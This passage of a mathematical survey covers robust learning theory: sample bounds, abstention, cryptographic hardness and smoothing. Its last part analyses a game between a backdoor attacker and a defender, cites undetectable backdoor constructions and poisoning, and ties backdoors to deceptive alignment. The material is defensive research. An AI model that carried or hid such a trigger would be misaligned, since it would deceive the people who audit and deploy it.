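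The vote needs order d* functions, each based on order d examples, so k is of order d·d*. The learner therefore succeeds once m is of order

(1/α) · (d·d* · log(d·d*/α) + log(1/δ)).

For d = 20 and the largest possible d*, the product d·d* is about 42 million.

### Optimal VC rates

For seven years it was unclear whether robustness really requires so much more data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that it does not. Let R* be the lowest robust error in the class. For every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set, they give an improper learner that, for every distribution and every m, has robust error at most

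R* + C · (√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1−δ, where C is a universal constant.

In the realizable setting, R* = 0, so order (d + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough. The agnostic setting takes order (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples. Both bounds match ordinary learning up to a constant factor, and no bound that holds for every perturbation set can be lower, because ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x}. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved the realizable bound independently and slightly earlier by a different argument, which makes an error in the result less likely. Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors.

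In the realizable setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri find a robustly consistent function for every subset of the sample and take a majority vote of these functions. Voting helps because an attacker must find one alteration that makes half of the functions wrong, rather than just exploit the particular flaws of a single function.

The proof leaves out each of the m examples in turn, trains the vote on the rest, and counts the number q of left-out examples on which the vote is robustly wrong. For each of these q examples, it fixes one alteration that the vote misclassifies.

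- Half of all subsets omit a given example, and at least half of the functions from those subsets are wrong on its fixed alteration. Each alteration thus fools at least a quarter of all the functions. A short calculation shows that at least 1/16 of the functions must be wrong on q/5 or more of the alterations.
- By Sauer's lemma, functions in the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of mistakes on the q alterations. Some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes therefore comes from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
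- A function trained on an example is right on all its alterations. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do.

Together these bounds give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d, which is false once q exceeds 60d. Each of the m examples is equally likely to be the new one, so after m−1 examples the expected robust error is at most 60d/m. This is 60 times the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth bound for ordinary prediction. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a high-probability guarantee by taking a further vote among predictors trained on initial segments of the sample.

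Training on all 2^m subsets is infeasible. Montasser shows that order d* + log(1/δ) random subsamples are enough, where d* is the dual VC dimension, and that some classes require at least d*. If a learner can access such a class only by requesting robustly consistent functions, and makes fewer than d* requests, its robust error can exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that three consistent functions are enough in ordinary learning. The number of examples needed for robust learning no longer depends on d*, but the number of training runs still does, and it can be about two million for d = 20.

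A proper learner can succeed if the class always contains a function close to the majority vote. Suppose that, for any collection of functions in the class, some function in the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissents. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then needs at most order (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples.

The optimal bound is compatible with an earlier result that seems to contradict it. Montasser and colleagues recount that Schmidt and colleagues found mixtures of two Gaussian clouds in n dimensions for which ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples but robust learning takes at least order √n/log n. The VC bounds concern the hardest distribution for a class, and for halfspaces in n dimensions, ordinary learning already takes order n examples on that distribution. Requiring robustness can greatly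 increase the number of examples needed on an easy distribution without raising the worst-case number by more than a constant factor.

For a particular perturbation set, the required number of examples can also be much smaller than the VC bound. If the class contains every function on an infinite domain and the attacker may replace any input with any other, only a constant function can have robust error 0. A single example is then enough to identify the correct constant, although the VC dimension is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open what determines the number of examples needed for a given class and perturbation set. They also suggest testing whether voting improves adversarial training, since adversarially trained networks often resist alterations of their training examples much better than alterations of new ones.

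### Abstaining on arbitrary test inputs

Attackers are not limited to small changes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which people posting explicit images evaded detectors with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle. In their model, m labelled training examples come from a distribution P, and the test inputs can come from any other distribution Q. A single function f in the class gives the correct labels for both.

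This task is impossible if the classifier has to label every input. For example, if P always produces the same input, the training data contain no information about the labels of other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain.

But abstention alone does not stop an attacker from finding one input that the classifier mislabels and submitting it repeatedly. Suppose the target is an interval and all training examples have the label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between them, and a learner that abstained in every gap would abstain almost everywhere. So the learner also receives m unlabelled test inputs. It abstains in any gap that contains many of them and answers 0 elsewhere.

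The algorithm, Rejectron, first chooses from the class a function h that fits the training examples. It then searches the class for a function c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction α of the test inputs, counting only inputs the classifier still accepts. If it finds one, the classifier abstains wherever c and h differ, and the search repeats. When the search fails, the classifier accepts and mislabels at most a fraction α of the test inputs, because otherwise f would meet the conditions for c.

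Each round removes more than a share α of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds. The region of abstention depends on at most 1/α functions from the class and contains no training example. An argument like the one for ordinary learning then bounds the abstention rate on P by about d/(αm), up to logarithmic factors. The error and abstention rates balance when α is about √(d/m). More precisely, with probability at least 1−δ, the classifier abstains on at most a share α of inputs from P and mislabels at most a share 2α of inputs from Q, where

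α = √(8d ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million examples of each kind, these rates are about 3.4% and 6.8%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar bound for an attacker who chooses the test inputs after inspecting h and the training data. They also show that for some classes no learner can bring the sum of the two rates below order √(d/m). Learning with arbitrary test inputs can therefore require on the order of d/α² examples even with perfect labels, compared with d/α for a known perturbation set.

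The abstention guarantee covers inputs from P because no useful limit is possible for every Q. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, abstaining on all of them may be right. The abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner could instead reject the whole test distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this model is equivalent to abstaining on single inputs when the learner must succeed for every training distribution.

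### Premises of the guarantees

With unlimited computation, a learner can robustly learn any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension against any known perturbation set, using at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning needs in the worst case. The learner must know the set to check the permitted alterations of its training examples. A classifier trained to withstand changes of size 0.1 has no guarantee against changes of size 0.2, or against a coloured rectangle added to an image. A learner that can abstain doesn't need to know the set, but it needs unlabelled test inputs and more training examples.

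A small robust error also requires a function in the class that achieves it. In the threshold example R* is 10%, and more data cannot reduce it. Imperfect labels do more damage when the test inputs are arbitrary. If the best function in the class has error η on both the training and the test distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates are both below order √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for this model and repeats that simple examples show a loss of this order is unavoidable.

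Unlimited computation matters because every vote relies on searches for robustly consistent functions, which are right on all permitted alterations of the examples in the search. There may be infinitely many such alterations. According to Montasser, an efficient method for this search would give an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting if d* is not too large. For classes with small d and d*, any computational obstacle to robust learning in this setting must therefore come from the search.

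## Robust learning in polynomial time

The search for a robustly consistent function can be infeasible even when the class is small and the data plentiful. Suppose that inputs come from two distributions, one for each label, and call a classifier robust if its robust error is at most 1% on each. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, and Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, separate the possible situations:

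1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can evaluate one.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find one from examples.
4. An efficient algorithm can find one.

The threshold example, in which an attacker can move a number by 0.1 across the cut-off, has no robust classifier because the two labels lie too close together. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Fawzi and colleagues proved that there is also no robust classifier for inputs that a smooth function generates from a high-dimensional Gaussian vector. Any boundary that splits such a space into two sizeable parts passes close to most points. This explanation is less plausible for photographs, because people recognise slightly altered images with few errors.

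### A robust classifier that is infeasible to evaluate

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example that uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of n/2 bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. Inputs labeled 1 are outputs of the generator, and inputs labeled 0 are random strings.

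For n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2^500 outputs, and at most 2^969 strings lie within 100 bit flips of at least one of them. A random string is this close to an output with probability at most 2^(−31), about one in two billion. A classifier that answers 1 within 50 flips of an output and 0 elsewhere therefore withstands any 50 flips. But an efficient classifier that did noticeably better than guessing, even on unaltered inputs, would break the generator.

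Trained image classifiers are accurate until someone alters the image, so a closer analogy needs a task that is easy without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues create such a task by adding a coordinate that reveals the label. Any learner can then classify by reading this coordinate, but an attacker can change it with a small perturbation.

Degwekar and colleagues use the same trick without any unproven assumption. Each input consists of the label followed by an error-correcting encoding of a random string x and one more bit. This bit is g(x) for label 0 and its opposite for label 1, where g is a function, such as a randomly chosen one, that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance. Once the attacker has overwritten the label, classifying the input requires computing g(x). However, generating the data also requires computing g(x), so no efficient program can do it. An efficient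 program can generate similar data using a one-way permutation f (a one-way function that maps the set of n-bit strings one-to-one onto itself). It draws z and encodes f(z) together with a bit that is easy to compute from z but not from f(z).

### A robust classifier that is infeasible to find

If g is instead a pseudorandom function F_s, anyone with the key s can classify robustly. The data source draws a random string x and a random label y, then computes a check bit c, which is F_s(x) if y = 0 and 1 − F_s(x) if y = 1. It encodes (x, c) with an error-correcting code and puts y in front of the codeword.

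For example, let x = 101 and F_s(x) = 1, and let the code repeat every bit five times. The input with label 0 is

0 11111 00000 11111 11111,

and the input with label 1 is

1 11111 00000 11111 00000.

A learner can classify both by reading the first bit, but flipping that bit reverses its answer. Someone who knows s can ignore the first bit, take a majority vote in each block of five, and compare the decoded check bit with F_s(101). This classifier withstands any two flips. Degwekar and colleagues use a better code, which lets the classifier withstand changes to about an eighth of the bits.

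Now suppose that the attacker sets the first bit of every input to 0, and that some efficient learner still labels 90% of these inputs correctly. To predict F_s(x) for a new string x, one could pick a random bit c, encode (x, c), put a 0 in front and run the learner's classifier. If it answers 0, the prediction is c, and otherwise it is 1 − c. The prediction is right 90% of the time, and labelled examples of F_s are enough to produce the learner's training data, so the learner would break the pseudorandom function. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing on this task against an attacker who changes a single bit.

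Permitted alterations leave the decoded string unchanged, so the earlier bound of 1,870 examples for 128-bit keys also holds for robust error if the learner has unlimited time. The difficulty therefore does not come from a lack of data.

Bubeck and colleagues had earlier built such a task from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which uses the product N of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's output, but without them this is infeasible if quadratic residues modulo N are hard to recognise. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan found a gap in the proof that an efficient robust classifier exists. The primes help only if a certain part of the string is intact, so undoing k flips requires trying about n^k combinations, which is efficient only for constant k. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2019 version and note that an error-correcting code fixes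 it.

They also give a task with real-valued inputs whose hardness requires no cryptographic assumption but is shown only for statistical query learners. Both distributions look almost like a standard Gaussian, except in a hidden subspace where they are well separated. Even with exponentially small tolerances, a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier.

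### Learning the distribution without learning to be robust

In the task with the pseudorandom function, the learner never learns how the check bits are generated. Degwekar and colleagues use another task, based on learning parity with noise (LWE with q = 2), to show that even a learner that has fully learned how the data are generated may be unable to classify robustly.

Inputs with label 0 are random solutions of 2n parity equations in 8n bits, and inputs with label 1 are such solutions with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination recovers the equations from the examples, so an efficient learner can classify unaltered inputs and even generate new ones. When the attacker flips a few random bits, the learner must solve noisy equations.

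The task's designer can hide n secret checks in it as a shortcut. Each check adds up an odd number of bits modulo 2, at most √n/3 of them, and gives 0 on every input with label 0 and 1 on every input with label 1. For n = 900, an input has 7,200 bits, each check uses 9 of them, and each bit almost certainly appears in at most 9 checks. Any 30 flips then change the results of at most 270 of the 900 checks, so a majority vote among the checks is robust. The checks follow from the equations, but finding such short combinations among 2^1800 possibilities is infeasible if learning parity with noise is hard.

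If the attacker can flip a constant fraction of the bits, no efficient robust classifier exists for a variant of the task. This result requires the stronger assumption that the noisy equations remain hard to solve even for someone who has had unlimited time to study their coefficients in advance.

### The win-win argument

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that a failure of robust learning yields cryptography. Their result assumes that some classifier has robust error at most 10% on each label, but that a single efficient attack alters random inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier labels more than 60% of them correctly.

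The altered inputs with label 0 and those with label 1 form two distributions. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at most 10% of the first and at least 90% of the second, so their total variation distance is at least 0.8. An efficient algorithm's probability of outputting 1 differs by at most 0.2 between them. A known theorem converts any two efficiently samplable distributions that are this far apart but this hard to distinguish into a one-way function, so a failure of efficient robust learning would yield one.

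The failure can sometimes be used to build public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an input whose label is that bit and applies the attack, and the receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. The sender must be able to generate fresh inputs, and the receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The parity task allows both, and the scheme's security proof is essentially that of an encryption scheme by Alekhnovich. The task with the pseudorandom function doesn't meet the first requirement, because nobody can generate fresh inputs without the key.

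Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images gave rise to public-key encryption. They offer the optimistic reading that efficient robust learners exist for natural tasks but researchers have not yet found them.

The theorem gives only limited support to this optimism, because it assumes that the same attack fools every efficient classifier. Attacks on neural networks usually compute the alteration from the particular network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether one-way functions must exist if every efficient classifier can be fooled by an attack tailored to it. For every time limit T, they can construct one attack that fools all classifiers running in time T, but the attack may take longer than T. The resulting function might therefore take longer to compute than to invert, so the construction does not establish that one-way functions exist.

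The theorem also requires an efficient program that generates the data. In the task built from a random function g, robust learning fails without yielding any cryptography, because no such program exists. It is unclear whether one exists for photographs, which come from cameras and scenes. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so finding one in a set of photographs would be odd but consistent with that belief.

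### Signatures that stop efficient attackers

Attackers have limited time too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks in which this limit protects the classifier. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of unaltered inputs, but small alterations can fool it on 50% of inputs. In the new task, the data source attaches a digital signature to each input x, and a new classifier checks it. If the signature is invalid, the new classifier reports tampering. Otherwise, it labels x as the original classifier did.

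An attacker who changes x must forge a valid signature on the changed version. Efficient attackers therefore still succeed on only about 1% of inputs. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by exhaustive search. Because the signatures are short, replacing one counts as a small change, and this attacker succeeds on about 50% of inputs.

The classifier needs the verification key, which ordinary training data do not include. Garg and colleagues therefore generate new keys for each input and attach the verification key to that input. An attacker could replace this key with her own and sign whatever she liked, so the data source encodes the key with an error-correcting code. Replacing it then takes more changes than she is allowed.

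A classifier that reads traffic signs cannot report tampering instead of giving an answer. For this case, Garg and colleagues construct another task, in which efficient attackers almost never succeed but unlimited ones succeed about half the time. They also prove that such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires computational hardness. If the inputs can be sampled efficiently, any such gap gives an efficient way to generate logical formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment, although no efficient algorithm can find it.

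Signatures reveal that an input has changed, but they do not help the classifier label the changed input. Computational hardness gives little protection when the coordinates of the input are independent. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that efficient attackers can then find successful alterations that change only a vanishing share of the coordinates.

### The objection that the tasks are artificial

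One objection to these learning tasks is that they are artificial, since photographs don't contain a pixel that encodes the label, a pseudorandom check bit or a signature on the other pixels. Garg and colleagues reply that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robust learning at all. They add that an attacker on any high-dimensional input has to search exponentially many alterations, so a gap between efficient and computationally unlimited attackers is plausible for natural tasks too. Degwekar and colleagues consider their parity task more natural because decoding noisy codewords was a standard problem long before anyone studied robust classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question, and one that is difficult to state because there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

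The constructions refute the general claim that efficient robust learning is possible whenever an efficient robust classifier exists, but they do not establish that computational limits make image classifiers fragile. They also show that a positive result must exclude cases where an error-correcting code places the inputs so far apart that even pseudorandom labels are robust. If the inputs instead fill the space, as they do under a Gaussian distribution, a robust function cannot change its label as often as a pseudorandom function does.

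### Boundary volume and randomized smoothing

When labels are exact, convex optimisation can efficiently find a robustly consistent halfspace, meaning one that labels every example in the sample correctly and whose boundary is at least distance r from each. Noisy labels make the problem much harder, because even without robustness, agnostic learning of halfspaces is infeasible for arbitrary input distributions under lattice assumptions. Efficient methods therefore assume a particular kind of input distribution.

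These methods control the boundary volume, which is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. Robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. If the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the classifier labels them by the sign of their first coordinate, the boundary volume is about 8% for r = 0.1 and 0.8% for r = 0.01.

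Randomized smoothing is a simple way to reduce boundary volume. To label x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs the classifier on each copy and takes a majority vote. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes fragile classifiers as having many tiny islands on which the label changes. An attacker can push an input onto an island, but noisy copies rarely land on one, so the vote removes the islands.

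Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound on the protection smoothing provides. If 99% of the noisy copies of x have the label 1, no alteration shorter than 2.33σ can change the majority. The worst case is a halfspace, whose boundary then lies exactly 2.33σ from x. Smoothing can also remove features that matter. If the label is 1 only between two parallel planes much closer together than σ, the vote is 0 everywhere.

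### Halfspaces with noisy labels

The standard agnostic learner for such inputs fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, and outputs 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 Gaussian coordinates changes whenever any one of them crosses 0. For r = 0.01, this function's boundary volume is about 55%, compared with 0.8% for the halfspace above.

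Lange and Vasilyan (2025) solved this problem for halfspaces in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. Their result covers Gaussian inputs and, more generally, suitably scaled log-concave distributions with light tails (log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is concave). Their algorithm runs in time n^Õ(1/α²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, and finds a classifier with error within O(α) of the best halfspace's error and boundary volume O(r + α).

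Let φ(x) be the probability that Gaussian noise of size proportional to r changes the classifier's output at x. The algorithm fits a polynomial, requiring that φ average O(r) and that at most about an α fraction of inputs be isolated, meaning that φ(x) exceeds 0.8. It then turns the polynomial into a classifier and flips the label of every isolated point. If φ(x) is below 0.1, any point within r of x that has the other label must be isolated, so after the flips the whole ball around x has a single label. By Markov's inequality, φ is below 0.1 for all but an O(r) fraction of inputs.

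The method relies on halfspaces having no isolated points, which holds because noise moves a point across a flat boundary at most half the time. It fails even for intersections of two halfspaces. For example, every point in a band of width r/100 is isolated, so the correction step would erase the band. If r is much larger than α, this would add more error than the learner is allowed.

### All functions with a small boundary

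Lange and colleagues extend the guarantee to every function with a small boundary, under Gaussian inputs. A function has boundary profile K, for K ≥ 1, if its boundary volume is at most Kr for every r. Given noisy examples, their algorithm finds a classifier with boundary volume O(Kr) and error at most α above that of the best function with profile K. Its running time is

n^Õ(K²/α² + K⁴r²/α⁴).

The obvious approach is to fit a polynomial P while limiting the average gap between its largest and smallest values within distance r of x, but computing this gap is NP-hard in the worst case. If the classifier answers 1 where P exceeds a random threshold between 0 and 1, an attacker can change its output at x only when the threshold falls between these two values. A small average gap therefore means a small boundary volume.

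Instead, the algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The predictor is Q(x, 0), and the values Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower bounds on the predictor within distance r of x. They are valid bounds if Q satisfies the self-consistency constraint

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a,

which requires Q to rise at least as fast in a as it can in any direction of x. To see why, take a point y within distance r of x and move in a straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0). While a falls by r, x moves by at most r. The decrease in a lowers Q by at least as much as the change in x can raise it, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). Moving from (x, −r) to (y, 0) gives Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r) in the same way.

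In one dimension, any smooth increasing function s gives an example, Q(x, a) = s(x + a). Its derivatives in x and a are equal, and Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) bound s on the interval from x − r to x + r. The training data contain no information about distances to the boundary, so the constraint has to supply it. The constraint is also convex, so the algorithm can minimise the prediction error while keeping the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) at O(Kr). Lange and colleagues report that this use of an extra coordinate came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model.

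The algorithm cannot enforce the constraint exactly, so it allows a tiny average violation and then smooths Q with Gaussian noise of size σ, which makes the bounds nearly valid around almost every input. The running time depends on σ. Smoothing a function with profile K introduces an error of about Kσ, so σ can be at most about α/K. A polynomial of degree k approximates the smoothed function with a squared error of about e^(−σ²k). Accuracy alone requires a degree of about 1/σ² = K²/α². But the average violation of the constraint can be at most about e^(−r²/σ²), which requires a degree of about r²/σ⁴ = K⁴r²/α⁴. Fitting a polynomial of degree k in n dimensions takes time about n^k.

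When Kr is at most of order α, the first term dominates and the running time is n^Õ(K²/α²). Statistical query learners need at least n^Ω(K²/α²) time even when robustness is not required, so in this range robustness adds little to the exponent. For larger r the exponent can rise to K²/α⁴, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds. The table gives exponents of n for particular classes when Kr is of order α, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

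| Class | Boundary profile K | Robust learner | Statistical query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | O(1) | 1/α² | 1/α² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | log m/α² | log m/log log m + 1/α² |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | O(m) | m²/α² | m²/α² |
| Convex sets | O(n^(1/4)) | √n/α² | √n + 1/α² |

The running time is polynomial in n for fixed K and α, but it is not polynomial in 1/α, which efficient PAC learning requires. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constant factors, so the algorithm is far from practical. The guarantee also covers only small alterations, because it is meaningful only for r below 1/K, and thus below 1, whereas a Gaussian vector in 10,000 dimensions has length about 100. By contrast, the efficient but unlearnable classifier built from a pseudorandom function withstands changes to a constant fraction of its input.

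The Gaussian assumption is essential for learning the full class of functions with profile K. If the inputs are the codewords of an exponentially large error-correcting code, every labelling of them is robust, and learning an arbitrary labelling takes exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues describe another recent method that works for every distribution, but it starts from a classifier that someone claims is robust and that the method can query at any point. The method either rejects this classifier or produces a similar one with small boundary volume. The radius the method guarantees is smaller than the claimed one by a factor of about √n, and for arbitrary distributions this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.

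## Backdoor detection and VC dimension

The attacks discussed so far alter the classifier's inputs. A dishonest supplier can instead alter the classifier itself, so that it gives a wrong answer on a rare input, the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Christiano and colleagues model this attack as a game. They prove that if the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension of the concept class determines her failure rate in detecting the trigger, up to a constant factor.

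### The game

An attacker and a defender play a game on a concept class of functions from n-bit strings to 0 or 1. A referee makes the random choices. The attacker knows the defender's algorithm.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f in the class.
2. The referee draws a trigger x* from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in the class. It is ε-valid if f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but f* and f differ on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
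4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She wins if she accepts (f, x) or rejects (f*, x*). She also wins if she receives an f* that is not ε-valid.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw any number of random inputs from D. A defender who guesses wins half the time, and the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some algorithm wins with probability at least 1−δ against every attacker.

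For some function classes, a valid backdoor rarely exists for a random trigger. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and f is a threshold function with a cut-off at 0.5. To change the label of a trigger at 0.8, the attacker must choose an f* with a cut-off past 0.8, which also changes the labels of the 30% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.8. A valid backdoor exists only if the trigger falls within ε of 0.5, which happens with probability 2ε. Even a defender who always accepts therefore wins with probability at least 1−ε.

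### Why the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger

Other classes allow a valid backdoor for almost every trigger. One is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit string, which has VC dimension 1. Let D be uniform and let f output 1 only on the string s. Unless the trigger x* is s, the attacker must choose the function that outputs 1 only on x* to change the trigger's label. This function differs from f on two of the 2^n strings, so it is valid even for tiny ε. But the defender can reject whenever the function she receives outputs 1 on the input she receives, because f does so on a random input with probability only 2^(−n).

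If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, she could let f output 1 only on x*, and f* only on another random string. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 only on a random string, together with an unrelated random input. (A small adjustment covers the case where the two strings coincide.) No algorithm could win more than half of the games, even though the VC dimension is 1. Requiring the attacker to commit to f before seeing x* prevents this strategy, which removes an existing backdoor from f instead of inserting a new one.

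The attacker would also win if she could choose the trigger herself. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper, explains that she could take two functions that agree on most inputs and use any input where they differ as the trigger.

### Model inspection and data poisoning

The same class shows why the defender needs an input. If the attacker picks s at random, f and f* each output 1 on a single random string, and nobody who sees only the function can tell which one it is, even with unlimited time. An auditor who must approve a model before anyone uses it faces this problem. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir constructed backdoors in machine learning models that auditors with limited time cannot detect. A detector that runs alongside the model has an easier task because it only has to classify the current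 input.

The game also differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts part of the training data and the victim trains the model. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that such an attack exists only if the class can fit the correct labels and also memorise wrong ones on inputs that are irrelevant under the distribution. This condition depends on the distribution and the correct function, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the class.

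In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies a further limit on poisoning. If a training procedure learns a trigger condition from labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. This limit does not apply to an attacker who writes f* directly.

### The best possible confidence

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

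max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. More precisely, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d−1)ε/2, except that neither bound falls below 1/2. If d grows with n, the confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε is o(1/d), meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

The proof of the upper limit constructs an attacker who takes a set of d inputs that the class shatters. She assigns probability ε to each of d−1 inputs and the remaining probability to the last input, s. For f, she picks a random labelling of the set in which s has label 0. If the trigger is one of the d−1 rare inputs, she flips only its label to get f*, which is also in the class because the class realises every labelling of the set. This f* is valid because it differs from f with probability ε.

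Flipping one label of a random labelling produces another random labelling. When the input is rare, the pair (f*, x*) therefore has the same distribution as (f, x), and the defender can only guess, even with a full description of the function. If the input is s, she wins by accepting. Rare inputs have total probability (d−1)ε and she loses half of those games, so her confidence is at most 1 − (d−1)ε/2.

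### Learning from small samples and voting

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′, and tries to predict f(x′). She rejects if her prediction differs from f′(x′). She predicts with the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth strategy, which has error at most d/m after m−1 random examples. But she can only label these examples with f′, which may be the backdoored function.

She therefore uses small samples of about 1/(5ε) examples, so that each has at most a 1/5 chance of containing an input on which f* and f differ. A sample without such an input has exactly the labels that f would give. She repeats the prediction with r independent samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

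For d = 100 and ε = 10^(−5), each sample has 20,000 examples, and the prediction error is at most 100/20,001, or about 0.5%.

- If she receives (f, x), an average of at most 0.5% of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, more than half are wrong with probability at most 1%.
- If she receives (f*, x*), a vote can be wrong because its sample contains an altered input. The samples are independent, so the share of such samples stays close to its expected value of at most 20%. It reaches 25% with probability at most e^(−r/200), which is below 0.005% for r = 2,000.
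- A vote can also be wrong although its sample is clean. Since x* is a random input, the 0.5% bound applies again, and by Markov's inequality a quarter or more of the votes fail in this way with probability at most 2%.

If fewer than a quarter of the votes fail for each reason, the majority is right. The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the defender loses with probability at most about (1% + 2%)/2 = 1.5%, and her confidence is about 0.985.

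Voting removes the errors due to altered inputs because these errors occur independently in each sample. It may not remove the prediction errors, since the learner may mispredict some values of x′ with nearly every sample. Larger samples would reduce prediction errors, but a sample of a million examples would contain about ten altered inputs, and the learner might learn the backdoor. The table shows both bounds on the best confidence for d = 100.

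| ε | Examples per sample | Prediction error at most | Confidence at least | Confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 200,000 | 0.05% | 0.9985 | 0.99995 |
| 10^(−5) | 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 10^(−4) | 2,000 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 10^(−3) | 200 | 50% | 0.5 (no guarantee) | 0.95 |
| 10^(−2) | 20 | no bound | 0.5 (no guarantee) | 0.505 |

At ε = 10^(−3), the samples are so small that the predictions may be no better than guesses. But the attack only limits the confidence to 0.95, so the theorem does not settle whether a better detector would work at this value of ε.

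Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting method from research on data poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows which input the learner must label and can replace a share η of the learner's m training examples. The learner splits the data into about 7ηm blocks, trains on each block and takes a majority vote. The attacker can corrupt at most ηm blocks, or about a seventh of them. The error is of order dη, which is optimal. Here η plays the same role as ε in the backdoor game.

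### The Boltzmann defence

Christiano and colleagues also give a detector that does not learn from samples. It draws a random function h from the class, strongly favouring functions close to f′, and rejects if h(x′) ≠ f′(x′). The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·|h−f′|),

where |h−f′| is the probability that h and f′ differ on a random input, and P is a prior distribution over the class. This is a Boltzmann distribution, as in statistical physics, with m as the inverse temperature. The exponential factor is approximately the chance that h agrees with f′ on m random inputs, so m acts like a sample size.

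The detector works because a small change to f′ has a limited effect on the distribution of h. If f and f* differ on at most a share ε of inputs, replacing f with f* multiplies the probability of drawing any given h by at most e^(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this factor is e², or about 7.4. So if a function drawn around f disagrees with f at x* with probability q, a function drawn around f* disagrees with f there with probability at most 7.4q, even though the attacker designed f* with x* in mind.

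Since x* is random, the average of q is the average distance between f and the functions drawn around it. For a suitable prior this distance is of order (d/m) · log(m/d). One such prior draws m random inputs, picks one of the labellings that the class can realise on them, each with equal probability, and takes any function in the class with that labelling. The detector's confidence is then

1 − O(dε · log(1/(dε))).

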